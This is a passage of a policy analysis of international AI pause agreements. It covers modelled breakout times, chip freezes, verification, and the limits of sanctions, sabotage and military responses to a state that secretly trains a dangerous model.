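Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. Modest changes to them greatly affect when the agreement ends. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8. At 60%, it would end at month 2.9. Gan says the dates depend on the chosen inputs and doesn't offer them as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

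The starting window also depends on rough judgements. The AI Futures Project puts China's catch-up time at "approximately a year" but doesn't explain why. If it were actually six months, the window would be below 6.89 months on the first day.

Another assumption is that being overtaken is decisive, which may not be true in Gan's own calibration. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position. The follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be. When the leader restarts, it pulls ahead again and is first to reach AI that outperforms top experts, at month 39.6. If the important thing is who finishes first, the follower's breakout would therefore fail even though nobody responded during the halt. The catch-up time matters only if a temporary lead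 is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. It is believable only if a government that catches its rival cheating would rather race than wait. In the main example it would, by 1.0 to 0.6, but the 40% risk of catastrophe in that race is much lower than the 80% that Gan calculates for the scenario itself. With an 80% risk, the half-share of control that a country could win by racing would be worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the extra loss of 0.6 from racing instead of waiting. The leader would do better to keep waiting, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

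Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In the 80% case, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4. It is unclear how the two countries would get through the first six months. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, restarting is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends at month 0.1. The main example gets 18.9 months because it uses a risk between these extremes. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which used it "for the sake of example".

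How much a mutual pause helps depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can, a 24-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme continues, the same pause reduces it only from 99% to 79%.

Gan's monitoring is also simpler than real inspections would be. Every finding is true and public, so nobody restarts because of a false alarm or argues over the evidence. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the military secrets that inspections might expose. On the other hand, the follower runs its entire normal research programme in secret, and inspectors have only about a 3% chance of noticing each month. Physical inspections of declared data centres should be much better at detecting a violation. A violator that ran only a tenth of its programme in secret would be harder to find, but on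 Gan's equations it would catch up about 18 months after the start of the halt instead of 12.

The growth of compute is the easiest assumption to compare with other forecasts. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 by forecasters behind an earlier AI scenario, expected the world's stock to grow by 2.25 times a year. At that rate, the window would reach 6.89 months between about months 30 and 35, near the end of the 36-month pause. (The earlier date keeps the starting window at 12 months, and the later one lets slower growth lengthen it.)

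Plan A assumes even slower growth. Forethought quotes a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, or 1.3 to 2 times a year. At the midpoint of that range, the window would shrink to the critical length between about months 51 and 65. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so with Gan's other inputs unchanged, the plan might get through most or all of its pause before the window became too short. That margin would largely disappear if China had far more compute relative to the United States than Gan's follower does.

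Despite these objections, a follower whose own research keeps getting faster will still need less time to catch up the longer it waits, if the gap and diffusion are held fixed. But the objections do show that governments shouldn't use the 18.9-month figure to plan the length of a pause.

### What a freeze on chips would change

Gan's proof that the window shrinks holds only if the follower's research speed grows during the halt. If it doesn't, a breakout that begins in the third year takes as long as one that begins on the first day. Gan doesn't compare halts with and without a chip freeze, so the freeze figures in the table are inferred from the model's published equations. They assume that no new chips reach the violator after the freeze begins, including during the breakout.

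| Month of the halt | Follower's catch-up time, chips keep growing | Same, if a freeze starts that month | Window for equals with a 12-month decisive lead, chips keep growing | Same, if a freeze starts that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 15.1 months | 12.0 months | 17.3 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 10.4 months | 7.02 months | 8.7 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.6 months | 3.86 months | 4.3 months |

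A freeze on the first day lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 15.1, because the 12-month figure included growth in its computing power during the catch-up. More importantly, the window then stays at 15.1 months for as long as the freeze lasts. A later freeze preserves whatever time remains. If it starts after about month 23, the window is already below the critical 6.89 months, and the freeze can't bring it back up.

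Freezing chip stocks when the treaty is signed would give even more time. Suppose the parties sign two years before the trigger fires and, without a freeze, would have expanded their computing power sixteenfold by then. If they froze it at signing but had the same capability gap and the same diffusion when the halt began, the catch-up time would be about 26 months. The gap might be different, though, because a smaller chip stock would also change how fast each country developed before the trigger.

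This suggests that the window shrinks because an agreement lets chips accumulate, whichever of the two kinds it is. A stock cap keeps the window from shrinking as long as its limit doesn't rise. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no such limit, so its window would shrink during a pause. The window would also shrink under the run cap that Scher and colleagues propose, unless their treaty's council used its power to limit chip production. This is again an inference, since Gan models neither treaty.

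The effect could be even stronger under a run cap. In the earlier examples, a state with 100,000 H100e needed 350 days for an overt breakout, including a 290-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. If its computing power doubled every six months, it would have 1.6 million H100e after two years. The run would then take 18 days and the whole breakout 78 days. Because the state already knows which run it needs, training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, whereas research in Gan's model speeds up only with the square root of that number.

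If a violator relies on a hidden stock of compute that can't grow, its research runs at the same speed with or without a freeze. But unverified work in declared data centres can grow along with the declared stock.

A freeze has to limit total computing power, because under a limit on the number of chips, a state could still add compute by replacing old chips with faster ones. A freeze also does not stop methods from improving. If methods improved by 50% a year, and this helped research as much as a 50% increase in compute, research speed would still grow by about 22% a year. The response window would then fall to 6.89 months after roughly five or six years, much later than month 18.9 but still within the length of pause that some proposals envisage.

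Gan's model can't show how much the freeze would slow safety research. The speed of that research in the model depends on the share of compute that a country devotes to it, not on total compute, so a freeze appears to have no effect. If more compute does make safe development easier, as defenders of Plan A expect, a freeze would give governments longer to answer a violation but reduce the safety progress made in each year of the pause.

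## What the other parties can do in the time left

To stop a violation after it is found, other governments have to agree that it happened, choose a response and carry it out, and the response has to take effect before the violator finishes its model. The earlier examples allowed six months for this. In practice it could take from a few days to several years, depending mostly on the kind of response and on how much the governments settled beforehand.

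### Why detection alone doesn't deter

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, a government that is thinking of cheating cares about whether it will end up better off. It may cheat even if inspectors are very likely to catch it, if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction.

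Iklé's earlier RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), discusses four consequences a violator might face. World opinion could turn against it. The injured country could respond politically, restore the military position it would have had without the agreement, or go beyond it. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than bold ones, and that the injured country might drop them if they interfered with policies it cared about more.

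Iklé also doubted measures that only restore the earlier military position. The cheater gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If getting caught carries no penalty, cheating is worthwhile at any chance of detection below 100%. A penalty as large as the gain lowers that threshold to 50%. But a country that imposes such a penalty has to spend more on its own forces and risk an arms race, so a violator may reasonably doubt that it will follow through.

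Resuming one's own AI programme is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, but it can also punish the violator if both countries value the pause. In Gan's model, a violator that provokes a race ends up worse off than if it had kept pausing, provided the threat to restart is believable.

Early detection matters more for AI than it did for a nuclear test ban. A country that discovered a secret nuclear test could resume its own testing and lose little. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification, points out that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". A late penalty can still deter a violator that expects to suffer from it. But a government that expects its model to make it dominant has little reason to fear sanctions that arrive a year later, so deterring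 it depends on whether other countries can stop the run.

### From a suspicion to a decision

The time a response takes has five parts:

response time = confirming + attributing + deciding + acting + waiting for the effect

The MIRI draft sets deadlines for some of these steps. A party that suspects another must notify it, and the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and say even five may be too many. If the explanation isn't good enough, the accuser can request a challenge inspection. Once the draft's Executive Council approves it, the accused has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. At best, inspectors would get in about six days after the first notice.

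That assumes the Council agrees at once. The United States and China can each block the Council's decisions, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The accused also has to approve the individual inspectors. The procedure could work well against a third country or a company that had deceived its own government, but it would be much weaker against the United States and China, the two governments most able to build a dangerous model.

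An innocent government might also resist inspection. Daley notes that the records needed to show what a cluster is doing can reveal how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power, or how its best laboratory works. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of guilt, and other governments may spend weeks arguing about what it means.

Attributing a violation means working out who is responsible for it. Suppose inspectors find 10,000 unregistered chips in an industrial park. The owner could be a company hiding them from its government, a front for that government, or a foreign investor. If a company is hiding the chips from its government, the local police can close the site the same day. If the company is a front for the government, other governments are facing a breakout and may have found only one of the sites involved.

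They also have to convince their allies. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration failed to build support for its claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently could not persuade critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. Both episodes made allies more sceptical of American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in any punishment.

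Governments that don't feel threatened are also slow to act. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. An AI model that endangered the whole world should prompt a wider coalition, but only among governments that believed the danger was real.

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the chance that the violation is real, C the harm from acting on a false alarm, and L the harm that acting would prevent if the violation is real. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when:

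p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose L is 100. If the harm from a mistaken inspection is 1, a suspicion of 1% is enough to justify inspecting. If the harm from a mistaken attack is 100, the government should be at least 50% sure before attacking. A long breakout time lets it start with inspections and collect more evidence before it considers anything drastic, while a short one may force it to choose between attacking on weak evidence and doing nothing.

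Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. This would save time in a crisis, although a government can still hesitate to do what it promised.

### How long the return of sanctions on Iran took

The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 is a useful test because the procedure was designed to be fast and hard to block. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA, allowed a participant in the deal to notify the Council of serious non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return, because the vote was on continuing the relief, not on restoring the sanctions.

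Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution that would have continued the sanctions relief. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to put off the decision for six months. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, 30 days after the notice.

The procedure ran exactly on schedule, and 30 days is quick for an international organisation. But a state with a million H100e that started a 10^27 FLOP training run on the day of the notice would have finished it just before the sanctions came back.

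The parties took far longer to decide to use the procedure. Iran first exceeded its uranium limit in July 2019 and announced it, so nobody had to confirm the violation or establish who was responsible. The United States tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, but most of the Council held that the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal. The Europeans hoped for years to revive the agreement, and acted only when their own right to restore the sanctions was about to expire. Iklé had predicted this kind of delay when he wrote that an injured party might put its long-term policies ahead of answering a violation.

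The sanctions have also been slow to work. Russia and China called their reinstatement invalid, and in November 2026, almost 14 months after it, Iran was still denying inspectors access to its declared nuclear material. The response therefore took six years to decide on and 30 days to carry out, and after more than a year it had not had the desired effect.

The parties to an AI agreement could do better on the first part, since a government that believed a rival was months from a dangerous model would feel more urgency than the Europeans did. But it would be risky to assume that sanctions would work any faster.

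### Which responses can stop a training run

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, lists possible reactions to a violation in a set of questions for studying past cases. They range from inaction and accommodation, through renegotiation, diplomatic pressure and breaking another limit in return, to sanctions and military action. Most would not affect a training run. The table compares the main options for AI, and its times are rough judgements.

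| Response | Time before it has an effect | Effect on a training run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | About a week with cooperation | None directly, but it can expose the run |
| Sanctions | A month or more to impose, often years to change a policy | None |
| Cutting the chip supply | Immediate for new chips | Small if the violator already has enough |
| Remote shutdown | Minutes to weeks, if the controls are already in place | Stops it, unless the violator defeats the controls |
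| Cyber sabotage | Days if prepared, otherwise months | Delays or damages it |
| Military attack | Days to weeks | Stops it at sites the attacker can find and destroy |
| Resuming one's own programme | Months | None, but it can reduce the violator's lead |

Sanctions have a mixed record even when they have years to work. After leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting UN sanctions weren't enough to stop its programme. But the American diplomat Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in the concessions it made then. In an AI breakout, sanctions would be most useful as a threat that both sides understood before anyone cheated.

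Cutting off the chip supply gains the other parties less time if the violator already has many chips. Suppose that without an embargo, the violator's stock would double every six months and it could add new chips in the middle of a run. Starting with 100,000 H100e, it would finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about 196 days. An embargo on the first day would raise that to 290 days, giving the other parties about three more months. Starting with a million H100e, it would finish in about 27.5 days without an embargo and 29 days with one, a delay of only a day and a half.

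Remote shutdown is much faster, because the acting and waiting could take minutes. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches, which would let either country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Another option is to place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. The draft treaty includes neither option because it keeps to "minimal deterrence".

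Both ideas would be hard to negotiate. A rival with a kill switch could use it to cripple a country's economy during an unrelated dispute, and a hacker might find a way to use it too. Chips in a third country are safer from that, but their owner would depend on the host's goodwill for its ordinary AI services.

The draft concentrates chips in declared facilities, partly because other countries can more easily monitor them there and disable them if necessary. Inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

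### Sabotage, attack and the risk of war

The MIRI draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort. If a party has credible evidence that another country is working towards superintelligence, it may sabotage that country's AI development through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. The party must normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it can skip these steps in an emergency. An 89-day breakout would almost certainly count as an emergency, so a government could use force immediately in the most dangerous cases.

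A party does not need the Executive Council's permission for this kind of attack. As soon as security allows, it must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the United States and China must both agree to any finding, the Council is unlikely to rule that either country's attack was unjustified.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a similar threat without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert operations against the training run and going as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this sabotage is relatively easy and that the AI superpowers already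 deter each other this way.

Covert sabotage has worked before without starting a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. But partial damage is much less effective against a state with a large stock of chips. Suppose a state with a million H100e takes 30 days to reconnect them and then begins its 29-day training run. On day 45, with 14 days of training left, an attack destroys half the chips. The other half can finish in 28 days, so the attack delays the run by two weeks. To delay it by six months, the attack would have to destroy about 93% of the chips.

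A state with 100,000 chips is more vulnerable. If an attack destroys half of them midway through the 290-day run, it delays the model by almost five months. A stock cap therefore gives the other parties more time to prepare an attack and also makes an incomplete one more useful. (Both examples assume that the surviving chips can still work together and have a recent copy of the unfinished model. An attack that destroyed every copy would do far more damage.)

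The obvious danger is retaliation. Parties to the MIRI draft promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation, but a government that has just broken the rest of the agreement is unlikely to keep that promise. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, when it had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, and either might see an attack on its data centres as the start of a larger war.

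A mistake could be just as dangerous. In a passage on nuclear warning that the blog Isegoria reproduces, the economist Thomas Schelling writes that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well, but gives its owner an awful choice when the warning is uncertain. He treats warning time and the ability to survive an attack as partial substitutes, since a country whose missiles can survive a first strike has less need to react quickly. Governments facing an AI breakout have the same problem over weeks instead of minutes. If they could survive a rival getting there first, they could wait for better evidence.

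Short deadlines can also encourage a government to attack before it is sure that a violation has occurred. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival's pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt others to act before it is too late. The violator can anticipate an attack and spread out its chips, strengthen its defences or hurry to finish, any of which makes the other side more nervous.

An attack can also end the monitoring that would show what happens next. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors and outsiders lost track of the country's uranium. Under an AI agreement, bombing the declared data centres could end inspections at every other site, including those where the violator might start again.

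Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could reduce these risks by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, making their data centres more transparent, and building them far from cities. Scher and colleagues also considered remote sites, but left them out because many data centres are already near cities and, in their view, governments could probably shut these down with little harm to bystanders. Announcing the steps in advance makes a misunderstanding less likely. It also lets a violator estimate how long it has before the attacks begin, especially if the early steps have fixed durations.

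### Whether a large stockpile helps the responder

The main objection to treating a longer breakout time as always better for the other parties is that limits on chips apply to them as well. A large lawful stockpile lets a violator build a dangerous model quickly, but it also lets a rival catch up quickly. Strict limits slow both down, which leaves a small hidden project with less competition.

Schelling made a similar argument about nuclear disarmament in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). If the great powers destroyed all their nuclear weapons, they would still know how to make them. In a serious crisis, each would fear that the others had already started rebuilding, and they might race to rearm. A country with a few hidden bombs or a short head start could win that race and dictate terms.

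Schelling concluded that the safety of a disarmed world depends on whether a small head start in rearming would be decisive. If it would, every crisis gives each country a reason to rearm first rather than wait. Countries that want disarmament to be stable might therefore keep some capacity to rearm, and protect it from attack, so that nobody gains much by starting early.

In an overt AI breakout between countries with equal chip stockpiles, the size of the stockpiles doesn't change the violator's head start. Suppose one country expels its inspectors and begins a banned run. If the other starts its own run two weeks later, it finishes two weeks later, whether each has 100,000 chips or 5 million. The head start could still give the violator a larger advantage with 5 million, because it could run many more copies of its model during those two weeks.

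Suppose a country secretly starts a 10^27 FLOP project with 100,000 hidden H100e. The project takes 350 days, including 60 for the steps other than training. The country's rival has only declared chips and needs the same 60 days for those steps. The last column gives the latest day on which the rival can discover the project, start its own and still finish first.

| Rival's declared chips (H100e) | Time the rival needs once it starts | Latest day to start |
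|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66 days | Day 284 |
| 1 million | 89 days | Day 261 |
| 100,000 | 350 days | Day 0 |
| None, with no chip industry | A decade or more | Too late before the project begins |

A rival with a million chips could fail to detect the project for eight months and still overtake it. A rival with 100,000 would have to start on the same day as the project, and one with no chips could not compete. If the only concern is who gets the model first, the objection is right, and deep cuts in chips make a hidden stock of them more valuable.

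The rival would also need people and methods. Research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft could leave it short of both, so 89 days is optimistic even for a country with plenty of chips.

### The argument over 100,000 hidden chips

The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry and the Plan A author who worried about hidden chips disagreed about the case in the table's last row. The author imagined a world in 2040 that had adjusted to having few computers, while talks on how to restart AI development safely dragged on without agreement. By then, a secret project with 100,000 chips might be a few years from automating AI research, and could reach superintelligence a few years later. In Plan A's scenario, 100,000 chips would be only about 0.05% of the world's total at the start of 2029.

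The critic doubted that anyone would try. The United States and China would agree to dismantle the chip industry only if both were truly afraid of AI, and the critic couldn't see who else could hide 100,000 chips. If someone did, the critic gave spies a better than 70% chance of discovering the project. Governments that had already destroyed their own chipmaking machines would then very likely bomb it.

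Another participant replied that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Each country could gain power from an AI somewhat more capable than would be best for both. If they feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by secretly exceeding it slightly. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

Gan's payoffs allow a rough check of who is right. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe from a secret advance. At 34%, the advance would be worth no more than a mutual pause, so a government would gain nothing by cheating even if nobody noticed. Fear of catastrophe can therefore be enough to deter a reckless dash for superintelligence. It is less likely to deter a small step beyond the limit, which might add only a few percentage points of risk, and a government could take several such steps.

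The critic also argued that a clever model is not enough to win a war. In a world with few chips and robots, the model's owner would first have to build factories, drones and more computers, and other countries would probably notice and attack. Under Plan A, these would already exist in enormous numbers. A secretly trained model could help its owner move a few percent of the world's chips out of reach of bombs, then use those chips together with the existing robots. On this view, Plan A makes a hidden project smaller relative to its rivals but gives it many more chips, robots and factories to take over.

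This is a good reply to the fear of military conquest, because industrial construction is slow and visible. It doesn't help against a model that can do great harm without much industry, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking computer networks. The critic accepted that a superintelligence able to build an invincible army in a basement would be a disaster under either plan. The Plan A author did not think it was obvious which world would be safer from a hidden project.

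Dismantling the chip industry also leaves the other parties fewer ways to respond. There are no chips to embargo and no rival programme to resume, so if sanctions are too slow, they have to find and disable the hidden site. They would have longer to do this than under Plan A, but could lose badly if they failed.

### An advantage for one country or a danger to everyone

A violation can create either of two dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A state might build a highly capable AI and use it against its rivals, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. A large stockpile helps against the first danger because the responder can use it to build a comparable model before the violator's lead becomes decisive. It doesn't help in the same way against loss of control, because another uncontrolled model doesn't make the first one safer.

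Another party can make things worse by resuming its own programme. Suppose the rival with a million declared chips discovers the hidden project on day 100. If it resumes at once, it will have a dangerous model on day 189. It will have won the race, but the first such model would otherwise not have appeared until day 350, more than five months later. If each model independently has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, building both raises the total risk from 25% to 44%.

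Resuming might still be right if the rival is much more careful than the violator and its model could shut down the violator's project before it finished. Both conditions are hard to meet in 89 days. A government may also be wrong to believe it is the more careful one, and its opponent will probably believe the same about itself.

Extra chips could also run safe models that strengthen defences, for example by finding software flaws or designing vaccines. Scher and colleagues consider defensive technology worthwhile but insufficient, because they expect some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological ones, to be cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while.

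If the model would be dangerous no matter who built it, the other parties have to stop the project in the time left after detection. In the example, discovery on day 100 leaves 250 days to confirm the evidence, put pressure on the violator and disable its chips if pressure fails. The rival's million chips do not extend those 250 days. If the violator has a million declared chips of its own, it can also use them to break out openly in 89 days.

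Governments will disagree about which danger is greater, and their position in the race may affect their judgement. Daley thinks agreements that give each side warning are most plausible when neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A leading country that expects this has less reason to accept monitoring, while a country that is behind may want to keep its chips as insurance. Both would accept deep limits more readily if they thought nobody could control the result.

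The threat to resume AI development can protect against both falling behind and the danger from the violator's programme, as long as it prevents the violation. If deterrence fails, a country that carries out the threat protects itself from falling behind but adds a second programme to a world already endangered by the first. A violator that understands this may not believe the threat, which is a reason to prepare ways of stopping a training run as well as ways of joining the race.

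## Agreements designed around a target breakout time

The MIRI draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both start with a limit, and their breakout times follow from it. Negotiators can instead decide how long other governments need to respond, then look for limits that leave at least that much time, as the JCPOA's negotiators did with their one-year target.

In September 2026 a writer on LessWrong proposed designing an AI pause around a target breakout time. The writer drafted the proposal quickly to publish it before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, and says it is probably underspecified in places.

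### A target of two to three years

The author thinks an agreement should limit AI so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need a set length of time to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. For setting this target, the author counts AI as dangerous if it can carry out AI research entirely on its own or if it enables biological attacks on people. The author thinks it is a mistake to freeze AI at today's frontier, ban a particular dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips or FLOP without asking how long a violator would then need to reach dangerous AI, because a harmless model can still speed up the research that leads to a dangerous one.

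The target breakout time is at least two to three years. The author wants to be confident that the actual time is at least a year, because institutions are slow and many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. AI progress is also hard to forecast, since better models speed up work on their successors. The author would much rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

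Negotiators could reach the target breakout time by restricting models, chips, or both. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Neither company has released these weights, so destroying them would set back everyone, including companies that train their own models on these models' outputs.

The limits could also become stricter after signing. In the paper's example, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7. The best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is only Model 5. If someone leaks a method that makes AI algorithms 20% more efficient, the treaty authority should strongly consider ordering Model 8 destroyed and lowering the ceiling to Model 7. If someone instead releases an open-weight model above the ceiling, nobody can recall it, so the authority should reduce the number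 of chips any one party may hold.

### Trading a stronger model for fewer chips

The author suggests that a pause that permits GPT-6 and N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. The training formula supports this if the weaker model needs twice as much further training. A state with a million H100e and 10^27 FLOP of training left would finish in 29 days, as would a state with 500,000 H100e and half as much training left. If the other steps take 60 days, both would break out in 89 days.

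The trade works less well if the violator still has research to do. Under Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute, halving the chips slows research by only about 30%. If the stronger model left half as much research to do, the agreement would have to cut chips to a quarter to keep the breakout time the same.

It also leaves out hidden chips. Lowering the cap on declared chips doesn't reduce a stock that a state has already hidden, while permitting a stronger model leaves less training for a secret project to complete. With 100,000 hidden H100e, halving the remaining training would cut breakout time from 350 days to 205. A government mainly worried about secret sites should therefore prefer a weaker permitted model and a higher cap on declared chips.

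### Can negotiators hit the target?

Rearranging the training formula gives the stock cap for any target:

chips = required FLOP ÷ (training time × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

A three-year breakout time, with 60 days for the other steps, leaves 1,035 days for training. The table shows the compute cap this implies and what would happen if negotiators wrongly assumed that training requires 10^27 FLOP.

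| Compute a dangerous model really takes | Cap for a three-year breakout | Breakout time under a cap of 28,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,800 H100e | 163 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 28,000 H100e | 3 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 280,000 H100e | 28 years |

If an agreement aims for a breakout time of three years and sets a minimum of one year, its estimate of the required FLOP can be off by a factor of about 3.4. That margin is small, because nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of ten. Better methods would use up the same margin in three years if they improved by 50% a year, and in just over one year if they improved by 3x a year.

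The proposal's chip limit applies to any one "entity", and its effect would depend heavily on whether that meant a company or a country. If 36 companies in one country each held 28,000 H100e, their government could seize about a million H100e in total and break out in 89 days.

Restricting models has a limit too, because existing open-weight models set a floor. The author believes that AI is one to two years from doing all its own research at current rates, and that open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Destroying every closed model would therefore put the world about 18 to 32 months from that point, and only the upper part of this range meets the target. To stretch 18 months to three years, research would have to run at half speed, which on Gan's assumption means cutting chips to a quarter. (Current rates include a growing chip stock, so a freeze alone would provide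 some of that slowdown.)

Even 18 months may be too optimistic, because the researchers would remember how they built the destroyed models and a government planning to cheat could keep a copy. Inspectors can weigh uranium as it leaves a country, but they can't easily prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model that fits on a single disk drive.

Repeated tightening would also be hard to negotiate. Each time, a government would have to make one of its companies destroy a valuable product because of someone else's leak. If the gaps between the author's numbered models were all 20%, three such leaks would bring the ceiling down to Model 5. After that, destroying closed models would achieve nothing, and the authority could only cut chips.

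Tightening a treaty's limits could be easier if the parties agreed on the rule in advance. The limits could fall by the measured gain in efficiency unless every major party voted to keep them unchanged, just as UN sanctions on Iran returned automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Governments would then argue about the measurement instead, and published estimates of algorithmic progress leave a lot of room for disagreement.

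The objection that nobody knows the danger level is harder to answer. A defender can say that every limit involves a guess about that level, and that setting a target breakout time at least makes negotiators state their guess.

AI-run research may be only a year or two away. In the podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the leading companies, which have far more chips, to get there in a few months if nothing restrains them. Someone who considers an agreement fragile for this reason should therefore consider having no agreement worse. This is a good reason to want an agreement soon, but it doesn't make a three-year breakout time achievable.

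### A capability trigger with a chip freeze

Several designs limit both models and chips without naming a target breakout time. One would pair a capability-triggered halt with a chip freeze that starts on the day of signing. The freeze would keep chips from accumulating and shortening the response window, but the work left after the trigger would still depend on the testers' safety margin.

How much the freeze helps depends on what kind of work remains. Suppose a state signs the agreement with a million H100e, and the trigger fires when its best model is 10^26 FLOP short of danger. The state would need three days for training and 30 for post-training and tests. Without a freeze, it might have 5 million H100e by then, but that would shorten breakout by only about two days. If the state were instead frozen at 100,000 H100e, breakout would take 59 days, compared with 36 if it had grown to 500,000.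 The freeze would also be more valuable if the violator still had months of research to do, as in Gan's model.

A freeze would leave ordinary users worse off from the first day, even if the trigger never fired, because companies that wanted to train a larger model would have to take chips away from serving their customers. Inspectors would also have to both count chips and test models.

Kokotajlo calls banning new data centres while allowing better algorithms "a very reasonable alternative plan". If the deal collapsed, the countries would need time to build more data centres before they could race at full speed. But he prefers to let the number of chips grow, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. A safer design might also need ten times as much compute.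 Developers could have that much within a year or two if chip stocks kept growing, but not under a freeze.

China might be the hardest country to persuade to accept the freeze, because it has far less computing power than the United States and a freeze at signing would preserve that difference. Equal caps would remove China's objection but require much deeper cuts from the United States.

### A low cap with fixed review dates

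The MIRI draft shows how a low compute cap could change over time. It requires a review conference every three years, although Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. Between conferences, the technical body can adjust the thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. To guide those decisions, the body can test models lawfully trained under the cap to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve. It would also watch for new prompting methods that get more out of old models.

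The reviews are meant to keep lawful models far from danger, so that a violator has more work left to do. If methods improved 3x a year, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years. Holding capabilities steady would then require lowering the training cap from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22, and the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100e to less than one. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at that rate, which is one of their reasons for restricting research. If methods improved 50% a year instead, the cluster limit would fall only to about five H100e over the same three years.

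Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. If a similar jump came just after a review, the technical body's power to act between conferences would matter much more than the date of the next one.

Lowering the run cap would do little to delay an overt breakout. A state with a million H100e that knew how to carry out a 10^27 FLOP run would still need 89 days, whether the legal limit was 10^24 or 10^22 FLOP. The reviews would have to lower chip stocks as well.

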